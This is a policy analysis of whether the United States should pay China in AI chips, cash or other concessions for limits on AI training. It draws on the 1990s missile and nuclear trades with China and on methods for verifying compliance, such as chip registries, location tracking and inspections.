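China needs at least 4 units, which cost the United States at least 4d. Once d is above 2.5, this is more than the 10 that the limits are worth, and no deal exists for any k below 1. The value of k does not matter because a deal that both sides accept cannot leave either with a loss. If the American gain V and the Chinese gain W satisfy V ≥ kW and W ≥ kV, then V ≥ k²V, which is impossible for a negative V when k is less than 1. The same holds for W.

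When d is below 2.5, k still affects which payments are acceptable. If d is 2, the acceptable payments range from 4 to 5 when k is zero, but only from 4.5 to 4.8 when k is 0.5.

Many people who oppose selling chips to China would give both k and d high values, but they risk counting the same fear twice. Powell's account suggests that Washington dislikes Chinese gains only because China could turn them into military power. If so, d already includes the reason for the dislike, k should be low, and it is more useful to argue about d.

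### What raises or lowers the security cost

A large American lead probably lowers d. Lieshout argues that states worry less about gaps in gains when their capabilities are very unequal, and the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. At that ratio, the United States may tolerate a shipment that would alarm it if the ratio were two to one. But each shipment would narrow the lead and make the next one more worrying, so d would rise as the payments went on.

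How much paying in chips would shift power also depends on what chips China would have had anyway. If a Chinese company buys 10,000 H200s in place of smuggled ones, Chinese compute hardly changes. If it buys them in addition to everything Huawei can make, all 10,000 add to Chinese compute. The second case is closer to the current situation, because Huawei sells every AI chip it can produce.

The United States could also use some of its gains from a deal to protect itself. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, points out that a state can respond to a stronger rival by arming, and is still better off with the trade if it doesn't have to spend its entire gain on this. Morrow concludes that relative gains should not stop trade even between rivals, unless they put a large share of their gains into their armed forces or divide the gains very unequally.

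For each chip the United States sells to China, the number it must add to its own supply to stay safe depends on whether its safety requires a fixed lead or a fixed ratio. If it needs a fixed lead, it has to add one chip. If it needs a ratio of nine to one, it has to add nine. American companies may not be able to get nine extra chips for each one that goes to China, because chips for both countries compete for the same factory capacity.

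Morrow's argument can also fail because of timing. *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade?* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) models two countries that divide their resources between consumption, future production and arms, knowing that they may fight later. In the model, trade today can alter the later balance of power enough that one country prefers not to trade. An American official might reason this way about chips if AI progress is fast, because the harm could come before new American data centres were ready.

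Refusing to trade can also harm a state's security. *Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman 1996) argued that states must consider how far economic conflict makes a potential enemy more threatening. That point applies to AI, although most of Liberman's optimism does not carry over well because it depended on a world with several great powers. If Washington withholds chips and Beijing responds by cutting off gallium or spending heavily on an AI race, the comparison should include those losses, which make d smaller than it looks.

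Beijing's own policy can raise d. In the previous section's example, a shipment was worth 60 to Chinese labs but only 30 to Beijing, because it set back domestic chipmaking. Suppose the shipment also reduces US security by 45. That is a loss of 0.75 for each unit of value to the labs, but 1.5 for each unit of value to the government that has to agree. But Washington might welcome the harm to Chinese chipmaking. If it valued that harm at the full 30, its net loss would be 15 and d only 0.5. Much of the dispute between Nvidia's supporters and critics is about whether such harm would occur, and China's determination to build its own chips suggests that Washington should not count on it.

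Chinese regulators' preference for using H200s in training also raises d, because the imported chips then go where they add most to frontier capability.

Finally, the effect of paying in chips could change if compute stopped driving AI progress. Belfield assumes that it will continue to, and notes that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2. Better methods could make chips less important. A given shipment would then be less dangerous, but China would also want it less, so d might stay about the same.

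### Substitutes for CFCs and chips for AI

The Multilateral Fund avoided most of this because it paid for substitutes, which were of no use for making CFCs. The new equipment might have helped Chinese refrigerators compete with American ones, but no government saw Chinese refrigerators as a security threat. The donors lost little beyond the money they gave, so d was close to 1 for them.

Paying China in chips would supply the AI development that the deal is supposed to limit. It would be like rewarding China under the ozone treaty for capping CFCs by giving it a larger CFC plant and asking it not to run the plant at full speed.

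The Fund's payments also made cheating harder, because an HCFC producer that had dismantled its production lines would have had to build new ones. A payment in chips would make cheating easier, because the chips would leave China better equipped to break the limits.

An AI bargain could imitate the Fund more closely by requiring China to exchange one kind of compute for another. A developer might take part of a training cluster out of service and receive chips that can run finished models but can't easily work together on a large training run. It could still serve its customers but would have less capacity to train a bigger model. This would be a good deal for Washington if inspectors could confirm the exchange. Beijing's reason to agree is less clear, since the new chips would not compensate the developer for the models it could no longer build.

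### Whether a cap would make the extra chips harmless

Supporters of a chip deal can reply that the limits remove the danger, because China couldn't use the additional chips to train models above the agreed level.

This reply is strong only if the cap is low enough to bind China without the chips. Call China's compute 1 and America's 9, and suppose each country agrees to use no more than 2 for AI research. America has to cut back, while China can't reach the cap even if it devotes all its compute to research. Chips that added 1 to China's compute would let it reach the cap, and its research compute could double. If the cap were 0.4 and China already used that much, the new chips could not legally add anything to its research compute.

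The cap would have to cover experiments and reinforcement learning as well as single training runs. Even with a well-designed cap, China would get three things from the chips.

A Chinese lab that received chips could run more copies of its models. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10¹² operations per token. An H200 working at a tenth of its peak speed could produce around 100 tokens a second, enough for two copies writing 50 tokens a second each. A shipment of 10,000 H200s would run about 20,000 copies, which could write software, do research in other fields or look for weaknesses in foreign computer networks.

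A common cap would make these numbers more important. If Chinese and American models were equally good, the side with more compute would have the advantage because it could run more of them. Equal models would partly meet Goldstein and Salib's condition that a deal must not keep China permanently in second place. But the United States would then rely on its larger supply of chips, which it would be giving away by paying in chips. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, choosing a transactional approach over strict enforcement could cut the American lead in 2030 from 17:1 to 5:1.

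A five-to-one lead is still comfortable for many purposes. Parrack argues that at nine to one the United States could field several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. That is reassuring if having more defenders is enough to win, but less so in computer security, where an attacker may need to find only one way in.

A cap on training would also not restrict military use. The armed forces could use permitted models to plan operations, sort intelligence and control drones, and more chips would let them do more of this. Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen on keeping humans involved would not prevent it, and neither government has explained how that understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

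China could benefit from more compute without fighting a war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) analyses a model in which arms influence how two states settle their disputes even while they remain at peace. Each state can agree to limit its arms only up to the point where the other might be tempted to attack. If military AI works the same way, a China with more compute could expect better terms in a dispute over, say, shipping near Taiwan, and Washington should count that as a drawback of paying in chips.

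The third thing is a faster start if the deal ends. In arms control, the time a country would need to go from breaking an agreement to having the forbidden weapon is called its breakout time. For a forbidden training run it is roughly

T = C / (n × r)

where C is the number of operations in the run, n the number of chips and r the useful speed of each chip. At 40% of its peak, an H200 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations and China wants to train a model ten times larger. With 100,000 H200s the run would take nearly ten months. With a million, about as many as the highest reported limits on H200 purchases would allow, it would take 29 days. (This assumes that a developer could link all the chips efficiently, which would be very hard with a million.) American developers could also start a larger run, and probably a faster one, but they would have much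 less warning.

The danger of a breakdown changes what a sensible payment looks like. Return to the worked example, and suppose that chips cost the United States only 0.5 per unit while the cap holds but 4 per unit if the deal collapses soon after delivery. China insists on receiving its 4 units at the start. If q is the chance of a collapse, the expected American gain is

10(1 − q) − 4[0.5(1 − q) + 4q] = 8 − 24q

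Washington should therefore refuse to pay in chips if it thinks the deal has more than a one-in-three chance of collapsing, even if it doesn't mind China gaining. If it instead offered access to compute that it could switch off when the deal ended, it would lose much less from a collapse and could accept a higher risk of one.

### Comparing the forms of payment

A good payment would be worth a lot to China, add little to its AI capability and stop when China broke the agreement. None of the available ones does all of this:

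| Payment | Value to China | Effect on Chinese AI capability | Whether Washington could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Whatever the amount is, but a strict cap might cost billions | Small while Chinese factories can't make more chips, larger later | Future instalments only |
| Older chips, such as the H200 | High for the labs, lower for Beijing, and falling | Immediate help with both training and running models | Future shipments only |
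| Chips restricted to running models | Lower, because they compete with Huawei's | More copies, but little help with large training runs | Future shipments; delivered chips only if the supplier can disable them |
| Rented compute | High while Chinese chips are scarce | Much like owned chips while the rental lasts | Yes, almost at once |
| Chipmaking equipment | Very high and long-lasting | Slow at first, then large | Hardly, though suppliers could stop servicing it |
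| Tariff cuts | Moderate, and mostly to exporters | Very small | Yes, at the risk of a trade dispute |
| Safety tools | Low as an incentive | Usually small | No, once Chinese developers have learned the methods |

Of the chips that Washington could offer as a compromise, those that only run models worry it least, but Beijing has the most reason to turn them away. It wants Huawei to supply that market and has already discouraged companies from buying the similar H20.

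Washington can easily interrupt sales of older chips. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that it stopped H20 exports for three months in 2025. But Chinese companies kept the chips they already had. Small, regular deliveries would be much safer for Washington than one large shipment, because China would have fewer chips if the deal broke down.

Rented compute is even better in this respect, but withdrawing it has drawbacks. A lab keeps any model it has trained on rented chips. Beijing might also retaliate. American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response when they restricted rentals in November, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). If they expected China to stop exporting gallium the next day, they might hesitate to cut off a developer that had missed one safety test.

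Chipmaking equipment is the worst choice for the United States to offer in exchange for limits. The machines would produce chips for a decade, and Washington would lose bargaining power as China came to depend less on American supplies each year. The offer might still look harmless when the two governments sign, because the equipment adds little to Chinese capability in the first year.

Paying in cash or tariff cuts would pose much less of a security risk than paying in chips. China could spend cash on AI, but it can't quickly turn the money into more advanced chips while its factories lack the machines and memory to make them. A tariff cut spreads its benefits among makers of furniture, toys and other goods. If it were worth $3 billion a year to China and a tenth of that reached the armed forces, they would have an extra $300 million a year, which is not much for a major power. American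 consumers would also pay less for the goods, so a tariff cut could cost the United States less than it gave China.

Washington could give China fewer chips by combining them with other payments. Suppose that in the worked example ordinary chips have a d of 3 and tariff cuts a d of 0.5. Paying China's 4 units entirely in chips would cost the United States 12, more than the limits are worth. Paying 3 units in tariff cuts and 1 in chips would cost 4.5. But a quarrel over tariffs could then end the limits on AI, which is the risk that worries Sheehan and other opponents of linkage.

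## What earlier trades of technology for Chinese restraint achieved

Between 1991 and 2001 the United States repeatedly offered China access to American technology if it limited its sales of missiles and nuclear equipment. These trades resemble a chip deal more closely than the Multilateral Fund does, because the technology had military uses and Washington could stop supplying it. In 2025 the two governments made trades involving chips, but not in exchange for limits on AI.

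### Satellites for missile restraint, 1991 to 1994

In the 1990s China wanted business for its rockets. The United States had allowed Chinese rockets to launch American-made satellites since 1988, and each launch needed an American export licence. In return, the United States wanted China to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of guidelines from 1987 that discourages exports of missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of the parts and technology to make them. The guidelines are voluntary, but American law requires sanctions on foreign companies that break them.

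The dispute began because China was sending Pakistan technology for the M-11, a short-range missile. The dates here come from *China*, Shirley Kan's chronology of satellite exports for the Congressional Research Service. On 16 June 1991 the first Bush administration announced sanctions that stopped exports of high-speed computers and of most satellites for launch from China. In November, after Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing, China stated vaguely that it "intends to abide" by the Missile Technology Control Regime. In February 1992 its Foreign Ministry promised to follow the regime's "guidelines and parameters" once Washington lifted the sanctions, and Washington lifted them on 23 March.

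The promise lasted about eight months. In November 1992 China delivered 34 complete M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to Senate testimony by a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, cited in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2003). President Bush had decided in September to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and the delivery may have been China's retaliation. If so, the trade failed because of a dispute unrelated to its terms.

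On 24 August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions over China's shipments of M-11 missile equipment only, because it had not concluded that China had shipped whole missiles. The State Department thought the sanctions covered all satellites, while the Commerce Department thought they covered none. American satellite makers lobbied hard against the sanctions, and the chairman of Martin Marietta complained to Vice President Gore that they made American companies look like unreliable suppliers. In January 1994, before China had promised anything new, the administration exempted commercial communications satellites.

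The agreement of 4 October 1994 was more precise than the one in 1992. China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) explains that this depends on the energy a missile can generate, whatever range and payload its maker advertises. A missile advertised as carrying 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres, for example, would be covered because it could carry 500 kilograms more than 300 kilometres. The ban was absolute, while the Missile Technology Control Regime sets only a "strong presumption" against such exports. Washington's waiver of the 1993 sanctions took effect on 1 November.

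The two governments left components for later talks, and American officials gave conflicting accounts of what China had accepted. A 1996 State Department fact sheet listed both the regime's guidelines and its annex of controlled items. But a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress that China accepted only the guidelines. On that reading, a Chinese company could sell Pakistan the parts and machine tools for a missile, but not a complete missile.

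According to press reports that Kan collected, American intelligence concluded that China had supplied blueprints and equipment for a missile factory in Pakistan, where construction allegedly began in 1995. Robert Einhorn, the State Department official responsible for non-proliferation, told Congress in February 1998 that China was keeping its 1994 promise on complete missiles but was still transferring components and technology, especially to Pakistan and Iran (*Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*).

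### The 1998 offer and the 2000 deal

In March 1998 Gary Samore of the National Security Council proposed a bigger trade in a secret memo, which the Washington Times soon published. China would adopt effective controls on missile exports. In return the United States would support China's membership of the missile regime, allow more satellite launches and exempt all future launches from the sanctions that followed the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

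It is unclear how much of this American officials formally offered. One confirmed discussing a higher launch quota in Beijing, while the State Department denied presenting a draft agreement on space cooperation. At the Beijing summit in June, China refused to join the regime but said it was "actively studying" the question.

By then the satellite launches had become a scandal in Washington. Failed launches of Chinese rockets had destroyed American-made satellites in 1992, 1995 and 1996. Hughes reviewed the 1995 failure, Loral led a review of the 1996 one, and both American satellite makers shared findings with Chinese engineers. According to press reports, a classified Pentagon study concluded in 1997 that this help had made China's nuclear missiles more reliable. That was plausible because the rockets were closely related to Chinese intercontinental missiles. Loral denied passing on missile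 guidance technology but later settled civil charges for $20 million. Hughes and Boeing settled theirs for $32 million.

So the reward for missile restraint may have improved China's own missiles, and trading chips for AI limits has the same problem. The scandal also led Congress to move satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the stricter State Department in 1999, which made the reward harder to deliver. A chip deal could suffer in the same way if a newspaper reported that the Chinese military was using the chips.

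In February 2000 the State Department stopped processing satellite licences to put pressure on Beijing. On 21 November the two sides announced a deal in which China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of the missile-related goods it would control. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) quotes an American official who thought the added detail was progress: "the more specific we can get with China, the better it is."

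For its part of the deal, the United States waived sanctions for past Chinese help to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, resumed processing satellite licences and agreed to discuss extending a 1995 agreement on commercial launches, according to Boucher's *State Department Statement on China's Missile Policy*. The waiver did not cover future transfers, according to the Washington File's *Excerpts of Boucher Statement* (2000).

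Both promises had a gap. American officials soon complained that China was still carrying out missile contracts signed before November 2000. Washington had promised only to process licence applications, which it could do without approving any.

By August 2001 the United States and China were each accusing the other of breaking its word. The Washington Times reported 12 Chinese shipments of missile components to Pakistan since the start of the year. China's Foreign Ministry called the intelligence fabricated (Wagner, *Washington to Sanction China, Pakistan for Missile Cooperation*, 2001). The ministry also urged Washington to keep its own November promise and remove "artificial barriers on satellite exports" (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Imposes Sanctions on China, North Korea Companies*, 2001).

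On 1 September the second Bush administration imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for supplying Pakistan. The sanctions blocked satellite licences for two years. A year after the deal, the United States had approved no satellites for launch in China. Even if Beijing had settled the missile dispute, an export would have needed a separate waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions (Arms Control Association, *U.S., China Make No Progress in Missile Talks*, 2001). China made four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none in the next three years.

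China did publish its missile export control list on 25 August 2002, two months before a summit and 21 months after promising it. The new regulations left out the Missile Technology Control Regime's strong presumption against exporting complete missiles. China applied to join the regime in 2004, but its members had still not admitted it by 2015, according to that year's edition of Kan's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. Chinese companies have continued to supply missile programmes. RFE/RL's *U.S. Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Suppliers To Pakistan's Ballistic Missile Program* reports that in September 2024 Washington imposed sanctions on a Chinese research institute and several companies that it accused of supplying equipment to Pakistan's programme.

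### Nuclear trade for restraint towards Iran

The nuclear trade went better. In 1985 the two governments signed an agreement that would let American companies sell China reactors and other nuclear technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, Congress blocked it until the president certified that China met certain non-proliferation conditions, and required another certification after Tiananmen. The agreement was still dormant in 1995, when Washington and Beijing began negotiating what China would have to do.

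A dispute over Pakistan almost stopped the talks. A Chinese state company had sold a Pakistani laboratory 5,000 ring magnets, which are used in centrifuges that enrich uranium. The order was reportedly worth only $70,000, but Washington held up Export-Import Bank loans for business in China while the two sides argued about the sale. In May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors, and the United States decided against sanctions.

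At the October 1997 summit in Washington, China promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran and to end existing cooperation after finishing two projects, according to the Arms Control Association's *Following Summit, Clinton Looks To Activate Sino-U.S. Nuclear Accord*. The projects were a small research reactor and a factory for zirconium fuel cladding, and American officials considered neither a proliferation danger. China had already suspended the sale of two power reactors and cancelled a plant that would have converted uranium into the gas used for enrichment. President Clinton signed the certifications for the U.S.-China nuclear agreement on 12 January 1998, and the agreement passed its review in Congress on 18 March.

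A proposed sale to Iran tested the promise immediately. According to press accounts of a closed Senate hearing, a Chinese state company was negotiating in January to sell an Iranian nuclear research centre hundreds of tons of hydrofluoric acid, which can be used in converting uranium. The sale documents gave false information about the buyers. The US government protested, and the Chinese government stopped the sale.

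Einhorn had argued that the agreement would give China this kind of incentive. The agreement made China eligible for American nuclear exports, but Washington would still have to approve each one and could withhold or revoke licences. Some members of Congress wanted to delay the agreement until China also improved its record on missiles and chemicals. Einhorn called this "moving the goalposts" and warned that if China met the conditions and got nothing, it would be reluctant to accept later proposals.

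Some of China's nuclear dealings with Iran and Pakistan continued after the deal, and others had happened too early for it to undo. China had already given Iran a blueprint for the conversion plant. In January 2003 the director of the CIA reported that some dealings between Chinese and Iranian organisations in late 2001 "may run counter" to the 1997 promise. In May 2004 China signed a contract for a second power reactor in Pakistan, just before the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided whether to admit China. The group requires buyers to accept inspections of all their declared nuclear facilities, but existing contracts were exempt.

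American reactors may not have been China's main reason for giving up the Iranian business. Iran had trouble paying for the conversion plant and was turning to Russia for reactors. Israel, an important arms supplier to China, also objected. Some of the cancellations might therefore have happened without the American offer. The acid sale is better evidence of American influence, because Beijing stopped it after Washington protested. *Reluctant Restraint*, Evan Medeiros's history of the subject, credits American diplomacy with a significant and lasting role in China's wider change of policy.

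China was slow to receive much in return. The first nuclear export licence that the State Department reported to Congress under the agreement was issued in February 2000, for tantalite ore. Beijing had given no general assurance that it would not pass American technology on to countries such as Pakistan, so Washington asked for a new assurance with each licence.

### The chip deals of 2025

The trades of 2025 took place during a dispute about tariffs and rare earths. In April the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, and China began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. After talks in Geneva and London, China let more of these exports through, and in July Washington agreed to license the H20 again. Treasury Secretary Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in those talks. Each country thus regained access to goods it had been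 able to buy in March, magnets for the United States and the H20 for China.

In August the American companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. China promised nothing. The payments were also small. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter to October, of which the government's share would be about $7.5 million.

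The autumn truce was a real exchange with Beijing. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and on 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and each government agreed to suspend its new rule for a year. Washington also cut tariffs, and China promised to buy soybeans. The deal covered export controls but not chips.

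The 25% share that came with the H200 approval in December is worth more. It comes to about $600 million on the licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the three months to late October 2026. But this money also came through an American seller, not from any concession by Beijing.

None of the announced terms of these four deals concerned AI safety, and neither government has said it asked for terms that did. American officials had chips to trade in every deal except the autumn truce, and they used them to obtain minerals or money.

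The deals also show how quickly Washington changes its mind about chip controls:

| American control | Imposed | Relaxed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales | April 2025 | July 2025 | Three months |
| Chip-design software | Late May 2025 | Early July 2025 | About five weeks |
| Companies half owned by blacklisted firms | 29 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | Six weeks |
| Chips in the H200's class | October 2022 | December 2025 | Three years |

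In November 2026, less than a year after approving the H200, Washington tightened its rules by restricting rented compute. Chinese buyers can't plan a data centre around rules that change this often.

### What a chip deal could learn from these cases

China kept its specific promises better than its general ones, but the wording was only part of the reason. Its November 2000 promise was more detailed than its 1992 promise, yet companies still shipped missile parts within months. The promises China kept best covered large, complete items such as ballistic missiles and reactors.

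The same thing happened with anti-ship cruise missiles. In January 1998 President Jiang Zemin promised to send Iran no more of them, and Defense Secretary William Cohen said in 2000 that China had kept its word on shipments. In 2002, the Washington Times reported that three Chinese companies under American sanctions had supplied cruise missile components.

A complete missile is harder to hide than a gyroscope, and fewer companies can sell one. The 1994 promise may also have required Beijing to give up little, since Pakistan already had its M-11s and would soon be building a factory. On this evidence, a promise not to train a model above 10²⁶ operations would have a better chance of being kept than a promise to develop AI responsibly. It would need wording equivalent to "inherently capable", so that inspectors counted the operations used, whatever the developer called the work. It should also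 state whether the cap covers training runs already under way, because old contracts caused trouble in both the missile and the nuclear trades.

In the missile cases, Washington also waived sanctions for earlier sales in 1992, 1994 and 2000, each time in return for a Chinese promise. A Chinese company that expected such waivers had less reason to fear the next sanctions. Similarly, if Washington stopped chip deliveries because a Chinese developer had broken a training cap, then resumed them in return for a promise to respect the same cap, the developer would lose only a few months' supply.

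Mutual doubt is clearest in the missile trade. By 2001 the United States had lifted sanctions three times but Chinese companies were still selling, and China had made a new promise without getting one satellite to launch. The chip deals of 2025 have given Beijing more reason to doubt Washington. If Beijing puts the chance that Washington will keep up supplies at s, a payment that would be worth p if certain is worth only about s × p. In the earlier example, China needed more than 40 to accept a strict limit. If it thought Washington had only an even chance of keeping up supplies, the chips on offer would have to be worth more than 80.

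The nuclear trade fits this lesson less well. Congress had set the conditions in law, and the Clinton administration refused to add new ones once it judged that China had met them. China had yet to receive most of the benefits when the agreement took effect. Doubts about Chinese conduct in Pakistan and Iran persisted, but the agreement lasted, and by 2014 the two governments were negotiating its renewal.

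## Whether either side could check and enforce the bargain

A bargain over chips could fail in the same two ways as the missile trades of the 1990s. Chinese developers might break the limits without Washington noticing, or Washington might stop supplying the chips or compute it had promised.

How hard it would be to check China's compliance depends on the limit. A ban on publishing model weights would need almost no inspectors, because anyone can see a model available for download. But a cap on training compute would need many, because training happens inside a building and the developer may never release the result. Most research on checking compliance, known as verification, deals with this harder case.

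### Counting and locating chips

Most verification proposals start by locating the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry in which data-centre operators list the AI chips they own, where they keep them, and any changes of ownership. Governments could use the registry to see how much compute each developer has, and so how large a model it could train. They could set one up in less than a year. However, the registry would miss unregistered chips, and it would reveal the size and location of a country's data centres, which commercial rivals and military planners would like to know.

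Inspectors can test the registry by visiting data centres and comparing serial numbers. They don't have to look at every chip. If 5% of the chips registered at a site were missing, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Governments could start such inspections immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates them as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras could cover the time between visits. Inspectors who only count chips don't need to see code or model weights, though they would still learn how the data centre is built. Both governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

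Location tracking is less intrusive. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip replies using a secret key built into it, and the time this takes sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore signals a chip and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this way of locating chips as highly effective and not invasive. They cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, a tiny sum for Nvidia. But the method works only once somebody has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so Washington couldn't have used it to learn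 anything about the H200s in storage in Hong Kong.

Researchers disagree about how soon location tracking would be ready. Avellar and Grunewald, who consider only methods that could work within about a year, include it and report that Nvidia is building it for its Blackwell chips. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that secure tracking was at least two years away. Much of the disagreement comes from whom they expect to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, while Scher and Thiergart want a system that would withstand a government willing to spend billions of dollars to break it. Tracking used to enforce a treaty with China would have to meet the stricter standard.

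In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster co-sponsors the bill that would require tracking, and Nvidia put nothing in writing, but the company's work on Blackwell makes his account believable.

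### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could keep monitored data centres within the rules and follow new chips from the factory to the building where they will run. They see hidden chips as the weak point. The research organisation Epoch AI has identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is, and Epoch has located the data centres for only 15% of all 20.2 million.

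Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which calculate as fast as the H200 but have less memory. Whether satellites could catch a violation depends on the cap. To exceed a cap of 10²⁶ operations within a year, a secret project would need about 8,000 H200s running at 40% of their peak speed, close to what a satellite can detect. A project ten times over the cap would need 80,000 and would be much easier to find. But if the cap were 10²⁴ operations, about 80 chips would be enough to exceed it, and no satellite would detect them.

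Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss violations elsewhere. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspected facilities that governments reported to it, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency now uses a wider range of information about each country. The Multilateral Fund's checks missed illegal CFC-11 for a similar reason, and scientists found it by measuring the air. For AI chips, intelligence agencies would have to look for violations that inspectors miss, using sales records, electricity data and informants.

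### Checking what the chips do

Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, they would still have to find out what the chips were doing. One approach is to account for the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 H200s has about 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ operations uses about 7 million. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for more than 68% of the data centre's hours, too few remain for such a run. The operator would keep a log, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the logged jobs to check whether the results match.

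Re-running a computing job to check it requires the developer's code and data, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running jobs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code and data. They say this would be difficult for two rival governments, and nobody has built such a data centre.

They find limits on data connections more promising. These would work like the slowed chips that Belfield suggested, but inspectors could apply them to ordinary chips by dividing a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128 with only slow links between them. Inspectors would need physical access but no code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on a data centre's connection to the outside world, which would not involve the chips themselves.

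With these methods, a cap on single large training runs would be easier to check than Westover and Sheffield's cap on all compute for improving AI. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, so from outside it looks much like serving customers. Scher and Thiergart focus on the first stage of training and say that governments might later need to restrict other stages too.

Shared tests pose different problems. Inspectors have to make sure that the model they test is the one the developer actually uses, and the developer has to make sure that the inspectors don't copy it. Nvidia's newer chips have a secure mode that could run an agreed test without either side seeing the other's data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this mode would hold up against a government's hackers, and they add that researchers are still working out how to test many important properties of a model. A test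 of whether a model can help with biological weapons might be good enough to use, but passing it wouldn't prove that the model is safe.

People can reveal things that measuring a chip would not show, such as whether managers told staff to describe a research project as customer service. Other agreements have long used interviews and whistleblower schemes, and governments could start them quickly. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a secret training run would be very hard to hide from inspectors who could question staff and examine hardware. That is plausible for declared data centres, but inspectors can't examine a site that nobody has reported.

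Interviews could also expose a lab's most valuable secrets, because good researchers remember the methods that make its models work. They depend on employees being able to speak freely, but a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to foreign inspectors could be prosecuted under China's state secrets and espionage laws. Beijing would have to make a promise of immunity that the engineer believed.

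### What strict limits would demand

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if developers built it with today's methods, shows how far inspections might have to go. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so DeepSeek couldn't legally train it again under the treaty.

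Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the banned level and about 18 days to reach the monitored one, so the rule would make a dangerous secret project difficult. But 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025. Universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies own that many, and they would have to move their chips to a monitored site. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips there at first.

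The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let developers train a more capable model with the same compute. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with this restriction. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would work technically if governments adopted it today. They admit that it would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and lack political support.

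A bargain with half a dozen Chinese companies over tests, or over runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, would need far less inspection. Inspectors could concentrate on a few dozen large data centres and tolerate some uncertainty about small ones. This is another reason for Washington to begin with modest limits. If it paid for a strict cap before inspectors had enough access, it couldn't check compliance.

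### How the payment affects the checks

One advantage of paying in chips rather than money is that Washington would know exactly what it had supplied. Nvidia could record each chip's serial number, and the licence could require the buyer to keep the chip at a specified site and allow inspections. If the buyer couldn't produce a chip, Washington could withhold the next delivery.

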